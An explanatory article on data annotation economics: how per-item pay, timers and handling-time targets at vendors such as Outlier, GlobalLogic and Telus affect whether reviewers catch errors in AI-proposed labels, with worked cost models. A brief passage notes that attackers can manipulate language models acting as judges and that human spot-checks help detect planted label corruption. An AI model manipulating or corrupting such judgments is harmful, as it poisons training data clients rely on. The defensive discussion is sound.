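# How pay, speed targets and quality scores affect whether data annotators catch errors in AI-made labels

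## What it means to review labels made by an AI

Data annotators attach labels to images, texts or conversations so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A label may be the outline of a car in a street photograph, the mood of a sentence, or a judgment that one chatbot answer is better than another. An AI now often proposes the label first, and a person then approves or corrects it. This is attractive because it saves time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports that work that used to take weeks can take days.

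The AI labeler is the model that proposes labels. Its output on the screen is the suggested label, which researchers also call a "pre-annotation", and the person who approves or corrects it is the reviewer. Reviewers often work for an annotation vendor, a company that uses employees, contractors or platform workers to supply labeled or checked data to AI developers, who are its clients.

### From the client to the training set

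An annotation job starts with a contract and a set of instructions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how such jobs usually run for data on chatbot answers. The client and vendor agree on a long document of rules, corner cases and priorities, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, runs for about six weeks. Clients expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones because of quality problems.

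A reviewer at the far end of this chain may know little about it. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge into Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Workers in Kenya did not know that Scale AI owned the platform, and some did not know what their labels were for, because the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". A reviewer in that position can hardly judge which errors would hurt the client most.

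*Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from building a model that finds objects from a description. The photograph showed a person and a blanket, and the description was "Segment the objects currently providing thermal insulation". To segment an object is to mark the pixels it covers, and the marked area is called a mask. The AI labeler masked both the blanket and the person, and a second model accepted the mask. A human reviewer then saw the photograph, the mask, the description and the second model's suggested decision, and had to click accept or reject. The reviewer rejected the mask, and the project discarded rejected items.

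Other teams correct the labels they reject. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built the training data for an image model. Annotators accepted or rejected each proposed mask, then checked whether the accepted masks covered every instance of the object. If any were missing, other people added them by clicking on the image. For *NightIQA* (2026), a dataset on the quality of night photographs, four models filled in each entry on a form where at least three of them agreed. People corrected the entries and referred disagreements to a senior annotator, and a random tenth of the finished items went through a second audit.

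An approved mask enters the training set and counts as a human judgment. At Meta, Carion and colleagues also trained "AI verifiers" on the accept and reject decisions from the first phase, and these verifiers took over much of the checking. In a test on pictures of food and drink, this cut the human time per item from 50 seconds to 23. But if the first reviewers habitually accepted doubtful masks, the verifiers could learn to do the same.

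Reviewing a preference label works similarly. Suppose a user has asked a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and neatly laid out but gives an unsafe storage time. The AI labeler suggests B. The reviewer has to read both answers, and perhaps look up the safe storage time, before confirming B or switching to A. Some teams do part of this work in advance. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on preference data, language models judged individual answers correct or incorrect in batches, and the annotator still read the answer but no longer had to ask a model about it.

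The finished pair goes back to the client, who uses it with many others to train a reward model, which scores answers according to the preferences in the data. The client then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. One wrongly approved B does little harm, but thousands with the same fault would teach the chatbot to give long, tidy answers that are wrong.

Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be mistaken. A preference label is therefore wrong if a careful reader following the client's instructions would reverse it. Annotators can also disagree about masks. Carion and colleagues found that single annotators agreed with the majority of their fellow annotators on only about 75% of mask checks. Errors are counted against a reference answer that somebody chose, and for some items that answer is itself uncertain.

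### AI feedback and the human spot-check

Training a chatbot on people's preferences, as with the rice question, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the preferences instead. It reads a prompt and two answers, often with a written principle to apply, and picks one of the answers. Its choices are used to train the reward model, and the rest of the process is the same. Leading laboratories currently use this method. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, to produce training data that includes rankings of possible responses.

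Much of the appeal of AI labels is their low cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single preference label costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI. Even if a person reviews an AI label for only ten cents, the review makes up about nine-tenths of the item's cost, so a vendor that wants to cut costs will look first at the reviewer's time.

Human reviewers are still useful because people and AI models tend to make different kinds of errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but bias remains because more labels from the same model repeat the same mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains formally that AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers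 one answer to another with a model's estimate, and that bias or overconfidence in this estimate can distort the training objective.

The fault may also be deliberate. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that attackers can manipulate models that act as judges, which endangers any pipeline that relies on their verdicts. A person who checks a sample of the labels gives the client evidence from a source that may not share the model's faults, whether accidental or planted.

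A reviewer can improve an AI's labels even if the reviewer is less accurate than the AI overall. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared an AI rater with paid online participants at judging whether a chatbot's sentences were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual participants on 75.1%. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the participants' majority vote was right on 71.3%. The participants were not trained fact-checkers, so the result probably understates what a skilled reviewer could add on hard items.

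### Four outcomes and two rates

The suggested label is right or wrong, and the reviewer approves it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer marks as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested label is right | Right approval | False flag |
| Suggested label is wrong | Missed error | Right correction |

Beck and colleagues call a missed error "undercorrection" and a false flag "overcorrection". The table leaves out the case where a reviewer sees that a label is wrong but replaces it with another wrong one. The label is still wrong, so the error counts as uncorrected.

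Two rates describe most of what matters. The AI error rate, p, is the share of suggested labels that are wrong. The catch rate, q, is the share of those wrong labels that the reviewer corrects. Out of N items, Np arrive with a wrong label and the reviewer repairs Npq of them, which leaves Np(1 − q). As a share of all items, the errors left after review are

p(1 − q).

If an AI labels 10,000 items with an error rate of 4%, the batch contains 400 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of them corrects 320 and leaves 80, or 0.8% of the batch. A reviewer who catches 10% corrects 40 and leaves 360, or 3.6%. In the second case, the client has paid for a human to check every item, but the dataset has almost as many errors as the AI's original labels, which cost a fraction as much.

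The formula includes only the AI's errors. A false flag adds a new error whenever the reviewer's change goes into the data. If the reviewer wrongly changes just 1% of the 9,600 correct labels, that adds 96 errors, more than the 80 that the good reviewer missed. With the same rate of false flags, the reviewer who catches 10% of the AI's errors leaves the batch with more errors than it started with. Anyone running a scheme that pushes reviewers to find more errors therefore has to track the false flags it causes, especially when p is small and nearly every label is correct.

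Beck and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the mistakes that remain in pre-annotated data are more systematic than those people make when they label alone. A model trained on the data can learn these mistakes and may then repeat them in the labels it proposes in the next round.

The AI's error rate, p, is hard to measure because the estimate often comes from the same kind of review. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on the use of AI in public comments on US regulations, one member of the team checked a sample of AI labels and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided. That suggests an error rate of about 5%, but the checker saw the AI's labels, as the team notes. Leaving aside correct labels that the checker wrongly rejected, such a check measures pq, the share of labels that were wrong and that the checker caught. If the checker caught half of the errors, the true error rate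 would be nearly 10%.

The protection a spot-check offers depends in the same way on q, the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose an attacker has corrupted 40 labels in a batch of 10,000, and a reviewer inspects 100 items at random. The chance of correcting at least one corrupted label is about 27% if the catch rate is 80%, but about 4% if it is 10%. At the lower rate, the reviewer would have to inspect roughly eight times as many items to give the client the same protection.

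### Why a reviewer approves a wrong label

Much of the research on low catch rates treats them as a problem of trust. Over-reliance means following the AI where one's own judgment would have been better, and under-reliance means overruling the AI where it was right. Appropriate reliance, in a definition that Jain and colleagues take from earlier work, means trust that matches what the system can do. Beck and colleagues borrow an explanation from survey research, where clerks have long checked codes that somebody else assigned. In this account, people save mental effort by relying on first impressions. They give the benefit of the doubt to sources they like or find familiar, and they assume that a suggestion has some logic behind it even when it is plainly wrong. A reviewer who does this believes that a wrong label is correct, such as a mask that covers both a blanket and a person.

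A reviewer without that belief may know that about one label in 25 is wrong and would probably find the error by looking more closely, but the extra time is unpaid. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) incidentally measured how much longer independent judgment takes. Two annotators checked an AI's emotion labels for 40 short texts. When the researchers hid the AI's labels and had the annotators judge for themselves, agreement with the model dropped only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. The trial was tiny, and the figure will differ from task to task. Still, under per-item pay, a fixed sum for each completed item, spending 50% more time on each item cuts hourly pay by a third. If the vendor also sets a handling-time target, the time it allows per item, the slower reviewer may lose access to the work as well.

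The two reviewers look the same on screen because both click approve, but they need different remedies. Warnings about the AI's mistakes or a better interface may help the first reviewer. They do little for the second, who already knows about the mistakes but would lose earnings by catching errors for the client's benefit.

In practice the causes mix. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between costs and benefits, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people over-relied less when a right answer earned them more. But Beck and colleagues saw no consistent effect from a performance bonus, and found that attitudes toward AI predicted performance best. Pay is the concern here, and the client and the vendor can do more about it than about a reviewer's attitudes.

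To reward catching errors, a pay design has to leave reviewers better off for making a valid correction than for quickly approving the label, even after accounting for the extra time it takes. It also must not pay them for flagging correct labels. The vendor therefore needs a way to tell valid corrections from false flags without hiring a second person to redo every item.

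## How annotation vendors pay for the work and time it

In most of the arrangements workers describe, the reviewer bears the cost when carefully checking an AI's label takes longer than the vendor planned. Some vendors pay a fixed sum per item. Others pay by the hour but put a timer on every task or set a target for average task time. Specialists such as lawyers and doctors often work on separate contracts at much higher hourly rates.

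Most of the evidence comes from workers, because vendors publish few of their rules and often require nondisclosure agreements. Discussing pay can also be risky. Fortune (2025) covered a labor complaint alleging that contract workers on Google's AI had been illegally silenced about pay. GlobalLogic is a vendor that supplies Google with people to rate AI answers. Levario, a task lead there, said the company introduced a policy on "social spaces" after Levario circulated a union survey about pay and benefits.

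### Pay per item

Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, notes that some annotation firms base their per-item pay on typical hourly earnings. If a firm wants reviewers to earn $12 an hour and expects an item to take three minutes, it would offer 60 cents per item. If the item actually takes four minutes, the reviewer earns $9 an hour, so the reviewer's hourly pay depends on the firm's time estimate as much as on its target wage.

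Workers earn the fixed sum only for items that they find and the vendor accepts. Krista Pawloski works on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, she explains that good tasks disappear quickly and that workers aren't paid for the time they spend looking for them. Mushro describes a worker in Caracas who logs on to Remotasks at four in the morning because all the tasks can be gone 15 minutes later. Even after hours of work, she may earn nothing, depending on how the platform's reviewers judge her annotations.

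Mushro also surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America, who named Remotasks, Outlier, Appen and Telus among their platforms. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The figure can't be generalized to the industry because the sample is small, the respondents volunteered, and Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, itself an annotation company. But it suggests that some annotators cannot count on payment even for finished work.

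### Hourly pay with a timer on each task

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises hourly rates but limits the time it will pay for. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (AlgorithmWatch, 2025) is based on contact with more than 200 data workers at Outlier and its competitors, including in-depth interviews with over 50. An on-screen timer records working time at Outlier, and workers have to pause it even for toilet breaks. When the time for a task runs out, they can abandon the task and stop earning, or continue into extra time at a reduced rate. On some projects, workers who also use up the extra time receive nothing for the task.

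An American with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document for Outlier. The system flagged two problems that had to be fixed before time ran out. The worker fixed one, could not work out what the other was, and faced losing the pay for the whole task. A former Outlier worker similarly told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that tasks expired unpaid after an hour. On another project, workers had two hours to get an AI to misbehave and lost the two hours' pay if they failed. The accounts come from separate interviews in two investigations, which makes them more credible, although the rules clearly differ between projects.

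A time limit like this heavily penalizes reviewers who investigate a possible error late in a task. Suppose a reviewer notices one in the 58th minute of a one-hour task. If tasks on the project expire, looking into it could cost the reviewer the whole hour's pay, while submitting the work as it stands carries no immediate penalty.

Some of the preparation for these tasks is unpaid too. John, a British contractor who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, started at $15 an hour and over three months did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Averaged over all 48 hours, his starting wage comes to about $11.25 an hour, below the UK minimum wage. Outlier's UK job advertisements do warn that lower rates may apply to onboarding and overtime.

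When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about accusations of wage theft, the company replied but did not answer the specific questions. Its general manager, Xiaote Zhu, has described the work as a flexible way to earn additional income and said that tens of thousands of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. Former contractors have taken the dispute to court in California. Steve McKinney, who sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleged that the company promised $25 an hour but paid only part of it, did not pay for training or overtime, and allowed too little time to complete tasks.

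### Hourly pay with a handling-time target

A handling-time target usually applies to an average, so a reviewer can spend longer on one hard item and make up the time on easier ones. Raters who work for Google through GlobalLogic and Telus call this target the average estimated time, or AET. A worker at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they checked facts all day, with five minutes per task and their times closely monitored.

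Under this arrangement, slow workers usually risk losing their jobs. Another Digitive worker recalled that the head of the Google rating projects told staff at a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", while the vendor was still competing for the project. A third worker there described the AET as "the almighty driver" of the work, especially after layoffs. Workers did not know how their colleagues were doing, so meeting the target did not make them feel safe, and some tried to beat it until they burned out.

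Annotators can also lose pay when they exceed the time limit. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, and expected to be paid for only five minutes if the check took ten. At $14 an hour, a rate that other Telus workers reported, the worker would effectively be paid per item, about $1.17 however long the check took, and a ten-minute check would reduce the hourly rate to $7. The worker was partly guessing at how the system calculates pay, but also recalled being told that time over the limit went unpaid.

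In 2023, Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cited Bloomberg's reporting that contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer from Bard, then Google's chatbot. One of their tasks involved comparing sentences in the answer with source passages. Google warned in its instructions that the answers might misrepresent the evidence or add information not in it.

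### Expert contracts

Specialists can earn far more than other annotators. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to teach and grade models. TELUS Digital has listed freelance annotation at $6 to $18 an hour, depending on experience, location and project.

Advertised pay varies widely even within one kind of work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the commercial job board AITraining.jobs compiled from public listings, compared platforms on December 4, 2026, for roles open to US residents. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one. The gap was widest in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners advertised $24.

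Advertised hourly rates do not show how many hours of work a person gets. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages a little over $133 each a day. A contractor on $150 an hour would earn that in less than an hour, so few of the 30,000 can be working full days at rates that high.

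Some of Mercor's work doesn't require experts. Its Musen project for Meta employed about 5,000 data labelers at its peak, at a base rate of $21 an hour. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor told contractors on November 11, 2025 that Musen was ending because its scope had changed, and soon offered them places on a new project at $16 an hour. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mercor justified the lower rate in its offer email by citing steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours. A contractor would have to work 31% more hours to earn as much as before.

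Experts also face time rules. Handshake, which runs an AI fellowship for such experts, tracks time automatically on its platform. According to its help page, fellows may work at their own pace, even over several days, if they stay within a time cap and meet the project's goals. This gives a careful reviewer more room than a five-minute target does, but the cap still limits how much checking the project will pay for. In a Verge feature on Mercor, excerpted by Longreads, Josh Dzieza writes that people can make decent money if they work fast, get lucky and satisfy each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

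A higher rate also gives an expert more to lose. The risk of losing $150 an hour should make experts more careful if the vendor judges them by the errors they find, but faster if it judges them by output. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more but describes even elite workers as expendable. Expendable workers are in a weak position to ask for more time.

Annotators with more expertise do not always get different work. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the vendor had recruited specialists in biology, but that people with and without doctorates now did the same tasks. A high rate may attract people who are better able to spot errors, but the time limit on each task determines whether they have time to look for them.

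### How client and vendor set the time

The reviewer usually has little say in the handling time, because the client and the vendor agree on it. The most detailed account is *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In the summer of 2022, Srravya Chandhiramowuli made four week-long visits to two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns. The fieldwork included 160 hours of observation, conversations with 30 annotators, 8 team leads and 7 managers, and nine longer interviews with senior staff.

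Clients bought work from these centres in two ways. Some paid for a volume, such as 50,000 tasks a day, and others for a headcount, such as 75 full-time annotators. Slow work under a volume contract costs the vendor money, because it must spend more staff hours on the job for the same fee. Under a headcount contract, the client has already paid for the hours, so it has its own reason to monitor speed.

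For each new type of task, the centre ran a trial, called "benchmarking" in the industry. Annotators worked for about an hour, and the centre averaged how many items each had completed. A manager then proposed that average to the client as the target. Production could begin only when the client agreed, and clients often pushed for more. On one mapping project, the trial result was 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70, citing samples its own people had worked through. The higher target would have cut the time per task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60.

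Shankar, an assistant manager, said a client might also argue that the team's earlier annotations had trained the algorithm, so annotators who used to complete 100 tasks an hour could now do more. Better AI suggestions do need fewer corrections, but a reviewer still has to read every item to find the remaining errors, which may be harder to see than the ones the AI no longer makes.

The managers who resisted higher targets were also trying to win more work from the same clients. One centre started with a team of five for a large corporation in 2012 and had over 1,500 people on that client's projects ten years later. A vendor hoping for similar growth may accept a target that is a few seconds shorter per task to keep the client.

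The trial tends to produce targets that are too tight. Kantha, a senior manager at the company's headquarters, complained that people can keep up a pace for an hour that they cannot sustain all day for several weeks. The benchmarking figures did not reflect this difference, and Kantha thought clients did not acknowledge it.

Once the client had agreed to a target, team leads enforced it hour by hour. On one team, annotators entered their counts in a shared spreadsheet and could go to lunch only if they had completed at least 25 items an hour. Das, a junior team lead, openly connected the target with bad labels, which supervisors rarely do. Das used the counts to predict mistakes, expecting that someone who had matched only 30 or 40 products in the morning, with a target of 250 for the day, would rush in the afternoon and make more errors.

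Annotators could also protect their scores by skipping hard items. Teju could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and neither could several colleagues. Ram, who sat nearby, advised Teju to skip the task because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues point out that when annotators skip ambiguous cases, the client loses the examples its model could learn most from.

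On another project at the centres, the client had contracted for annotators but no quality checkers. The centre checked every task anyway, at its own expense, and reported 99.5% accuracy, hoping the client would pay for checkers later. "Right now, the client is not that focussed on quality," a manager explained. The checking was a sales investment, and the centre could stop it if the client never paid for checkers.

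Some speed targets become conventions across vendors. Chandhiramowuli's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* quotes a senior annotation manager in India who called six seconds the "industry standard" for drawing a box around an object. At that rate, an annotator working without a pause would draw 600 boxes an hour. One manager's account doesn't prove that every vendor uses this figure, but a vendor will have trouble getting ten seconds per box from a client that has heard six is normal.

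Short time limits do not always make the work much worse. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, had people classify images under different time limits and found that performance fell only slightly as viewing time got shorter. They recommend limits to make hourly pay more predictable and avoid underpaying slower workers. But checking an essay for false claims takes longer than recognizing an image, which people can often do at a glance.

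### What US workers reported

The 2025 report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity gives figures for several of these complaints. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity campaigns on labor conditions in technology. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The sample was not random, and people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

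Workers earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Part-time employees earned $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors both earned around $21.

| Workers' reports | Share |
|---|---|
| The job sets average estimated times | 69% |
| These times are often too short for accurate work | More than half of those with such times |
| They skip or escalate tasks at least once in a while because the time is too short | More than 60% |
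| They do so frequently every week | 33% |
| They wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| They wait more than eight hours a week for tasks | 26% |
| They receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| They receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |

The figures on skipping are the most useful for judging the labels because they cover what people did, not only how they felt about the targets. Skipping a task, or escalating it to someone more senior, can keep a rushed judgment out of the data if the vendor allows it. According to the report, Google narrowed the option to skip in late 2024. It had encouraged raters to skip specialized content they lacked the expertise to judge, but began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

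Unpaid waiting lowers effective hourly pay and adds to the pressure to work fast when tasks arrive. A worker with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. If that worker also spends eight hours waiting unpaid, the effective rate is less than $12 an hour. Only 22 respondents had worked out their effective pay in this way, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

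Suspension is the harshest sanction in the report. Vendors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss certain metrics, and may lock them out until they pass a new test. The report gives the share of respondents who had been suspended as 31% but also describes it as "nearly a quarter", so the true figure is unclear. Of those workers, 88% received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months after a notice about community guidelines, got what looked like a template reply from support, and returned only because a manager stepped in. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended their account while it owed them $20 to $30 in earnings, and never paid.

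A worker on the median wage loses $435 if suspended for a week, but only $1.25 by spending five unpaid minutes on a careful check. Workers who do not know what triggers a suspension may therefore stay well within every limit they can see, including the time limit.

The survey probably describes employees better than gig workers, because about four in five respondents were employees. Oxford Economics, which surveyed about 900 US annotators for a more favorable report on the industry, estimates that annotation directly supported nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" in 2024 and only 9,000 additional full-time jobs. The categories do not match exactly, since some part-time employees may count as flexible workers. Still, the union's sample is likely to underrepresent contractors on platforms such as Outlier, who were the group most likely to report unpaid training, at 56%.

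### Which of these jobs involve checking an AI

Many of the workers in these accounts label from scratch. Annotators draw the six-second box on an unlabeled image, and those on the mapping project in India outlined buildings. Search quality raters at Telus judge which of two sets of Google results serves the user better. Workers in such jobs label hastily when targets are tight, but they still have to produce each label themselves.

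People who rate chatbot answers look for mistakes in AI-written text, but they usually decide the rating themselves. Most of the evidence from GlobalLogic and Outlier concerns this kind of work. It shows how vendors time the checking of AI output, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when reviewers see a suggested rating that they can simply approve.

A few jobs match that description more closely. One Indian team verified road signs and turn restrictions that a mapping system had recognized automatically. Another team, of nearly 100 people, checked bills for shops without checkouts, where an AI tracks what customers take and charges them for it. To check one family's bill, three or four annotators each followed a different child through the video to see which items had ended up in the basket. The centre credited each verdict to a single annotator, so its figures did not record the others'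 help.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues reproduce a weekly time report from this project, with the figures altered for confidentiality. The bill check exceeded its 4.9-minute target on all seven days, by up to 2.3 minutes, while the shorter tasks mostly met their targets. The altered figures don't allow a precise comparison, but they are consistent with a job in which annotators must reconstruct what happened to verify the AI's answer.

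In the United States, a Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks that were "literally about rating AI tasks". Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said in a 2025 interview that raters who did not know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's own model, rather than spend an hour on independent research. This kept the task to about five minutes, but it also meant that raters checked one AI's output against another's, or even against the same model's, while the client's records showed a human judgment.

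At Accenture, technical writers who work on Google projects correct text from an AI tool. Tahlia Kirk, one of the writers, estimated that they spend a quarter of the day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wants proof that the tool introduced a given error, so the writers have to search the document's version history. But the proof makes little difference, Kirk said, because the writers are supposed to fix all the tool's errors before the client sees the text.

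## Why approving earns more than checking under per-item pay

Under per-item pay, a reviewer can earn about five times as much by approving every suggested label unread as by checking each one. This estimate uses illustrative figures, though some real timings come close to them.

### An hour of approving and an hour of checking

Suppose an item pays 2 cents, whatever the reviewer does with it. Approving the label unread takes 5 seconds. Checking it properly takes 25 seconds, including the final click, and correcting a wrong label takes 60 more. The AI gets 4% of labels wrong.

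A reviewer who approves everything unread completes 720 items an hour and earns $14.40. A reviewer who checks everything spends 25 seconds on each item and another 60 on one item in 25, so the average is

25 + 0.04 × 60 = 27.4 seconds.

At that pace, the reviewer completes about 131 items an hour and earns $2.63. Reviewers can also check only some items. The table assumes they pick these at random and find every error in them.

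| Share of items checked | Average time per item | Hourly earnings | Errors left in 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 seconds | $14.40 | 400 |
| 10% | 7.2 seconds | $9.94 | 360 |
| 25% | 10.6 seconds | $6.79 | 300 |
| 50% | 16.2 seconds | $4.44 | 200 |
| All | 27.4 seconds | $2.63 | 0 |

A reviewer paid per item who checks one item in ten gives up nearly a third of their earnings and removes only a tenth of the errors.

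Raising the rate doesn't close the gap. For careful reviewers to earn $12 an hour, the vendor would have to pay just over 9 cents an item, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would then earn nearly $66 an hour. Let w be the pay per item, a the time to approve unread, c the time to check, k the time to correct and p the share of items that need correcting. Unread approval earns w/a per second and full checking earns w/(c + pk), so changing w doesn't change the ratio between them. Checking would pay as well only if c + pk were no greater than a, which is impossible when checking an item takes longer than approving it unread.

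A reviewer has to check 25 items on average to find one error. Checking them takes 500 seconds longer than approving them unread, and correcting the error takes another 60. In those 560 seconds, the reviewer could have approved 112 more items and earned $2.24. Nearly nine-tenths of that time goes to checking labels, most of which are correct.

Two of the assumed times have rough counterparts in real projects. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset on how long everyday events last, the researchers required crowdworkers to spend at least 5 seconds on each task. The assumed checking time is similar to one implied by Meta's test on pictures of food and drink. Carion and colleagues report that when the named food was not in the picture, an item took 30 seconds if people did all the work and 6 seconds if AI verifiers did the checking, which suggests that human checking took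 about 24 seconds. When the food was present, the same subtraction gives 55 seconds. These items were slow partly because annotators had to look up unfamiliar foods.

The calculation leaves out fines and quality scores, either of which could change the reviewer's choice.

### An hourly wage with a 15-second target

Now suppose the vendor pays by the hour and sets a handling-time target of 15 seconds. The reviewer earns nothing extra by rushing but has to keep the average down. If s is the share of items that the reviewer checks fully, then

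5(1 − s) + 27.4s = 15,

which gives s = 10/22.4, or about 45%. The reviewer has to approve the other 55% unread. If the reviewer picks items at random and finds every error in the ones they check, the catch rate is 45% and the batch keeps an error rate of 2.2%. Conscientiousness can't raise the catch rate any further unless the reviewer misses the target or finds a better way to use the time.

Each unread approval frees 10 seconds, just enough to check one correct label. A wrong label takes 85 seconds to check and correct, so the reviewer needs seven unread approvals to bring the average back to the 15-second target. Each second the client cuts from the target lowers the share of labels that can be checked by about 4.5 percentage points. A vendor that agrees to 12 seconds instead of 15 reduces that share from 45% to 31%.

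A reviewer could beat the 45% by checking the labels that seem most likely to be wrong, or by looking briefly at every item. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much effort to put into checking an AI's output. It assumes diminishing returns, so the first moments of checking find more errors than later ones. If that holds, a short look at every item catches more errors than a thorough check of less than half of them. The assumption is plausible for a mask that spills over the edge of an object, but less so for the chatbot answer about cooked rice, because the reviewer can't confirm the storage time without looking it up.

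### Scarce work, conscientious reviewers and easy checks

A reviewer can earn $14.40 an hour only if they never run out of items. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) used a browser plugin to track 100 MTurk workers for a week. The workers completed a median of 30 tasks a day and spent a third of their time on unpaid activities, such as searching for work. Their median pay was $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 with the unpaid time included, so the careful reviewer's $2.63 would have been close to typical pay on that market.

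Unpaid time spent searching for items reduces the pay advantage of rushing. If finding each item took 10 unpaid seconds, the reviewer who approved everything would earn $4.80 an hour and the one who checked everything would earn $1.93. The first would earn two and a half times as much as the second, compared with five and a half times as much if there were no search time.

The effect of scarcity also depends on how the vendor assigns work. If each reviewer gets 131 items a day, one who simply approves them and one who checks them both earn $2.62, but the first finishes in 11 minutes and the second in an hour. A reviewer with no other paid work might well use the hour. The worker in Caracas who logs on at four in the morning is on a platform where workers compete for the same items. There, scarcity discourages checking, because others take the remaining items while a careful reviewer is still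 working.

Some reviewers care whether the labels are correct, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers gain when the task succeeds and lose when it fails, and they check only if the expected gain from finding and repairing errors exceeds the cost of checking. In the example here, a reviewer would have to value one corrected label at more than $2.24, the pay for 112 items. For someone whose time is worth only $3 an hour in other uses, the threshold falls to 47 cents, the value of the 560 seconds.

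In Huang and colleagues' model, workers know exactly how reliable the AI is and have no bias in its favor, yet some still submit its output unchecked. A low catch rate therefore does not prove that reviewers trust the AI too much. In the model, workers who are bad at finding errors are the most likely to skip checking, because the effort gains them little.

Checking also costs the reviewer more per error caught if they miss some errors in the items they check. In the example, a reviewer who finds only 80% of them gives up $2.74 for each one caught. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. The clinician averaged 172.5 seconds per case alone and 116.8 with the AI's output. The fitted model implies that the clinician spent most of the assisted time checking but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate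 rests on a difference of one case, because the AI alone was right on 14 cases and the clinician with the AI on 15. It is too weak to establish the catch rate, but it illustrates how a reviewer can spend a long time on an item and still miss the error.

Some items take little longer to check than to approve. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators took an average of 1.3 to 3.5 seconds to review an image for one class of object and mark any they found. Drawing or reviewing a box around an object took 6.3 to 11.6 seconds. Suppose that approving an item unread takes 5 seconds, checking it takes 6, and correcting an error takes 10. Full checking then earns $11.25 an hour, and each error caught costs the reviewer 14 cents in lost pay. With a loss that small, ordinary conscientiousness might be enough to keep reviewers checking, and the 15-second target would leave time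 to check every item.

### Errors that are slow to correct

Once a reviewer has noticed an error, they earn 2 cents whether they approve the label or correct it, and the time spent finding the error is lost either way. A 60-second correction costs them 24 cents, because they could have approved 12 other labels unread in that time. A 5-second correction costs only 2 cents. A reviewer willing to lose up to 10 cents per correction will fix errors that take up to 25 seconds and approve the slower ones.

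Beck and colleagues expected the same of annotators, partly because survey researchers have long seen people learn to avoid answers that bring extra work, such as a follow-up question.

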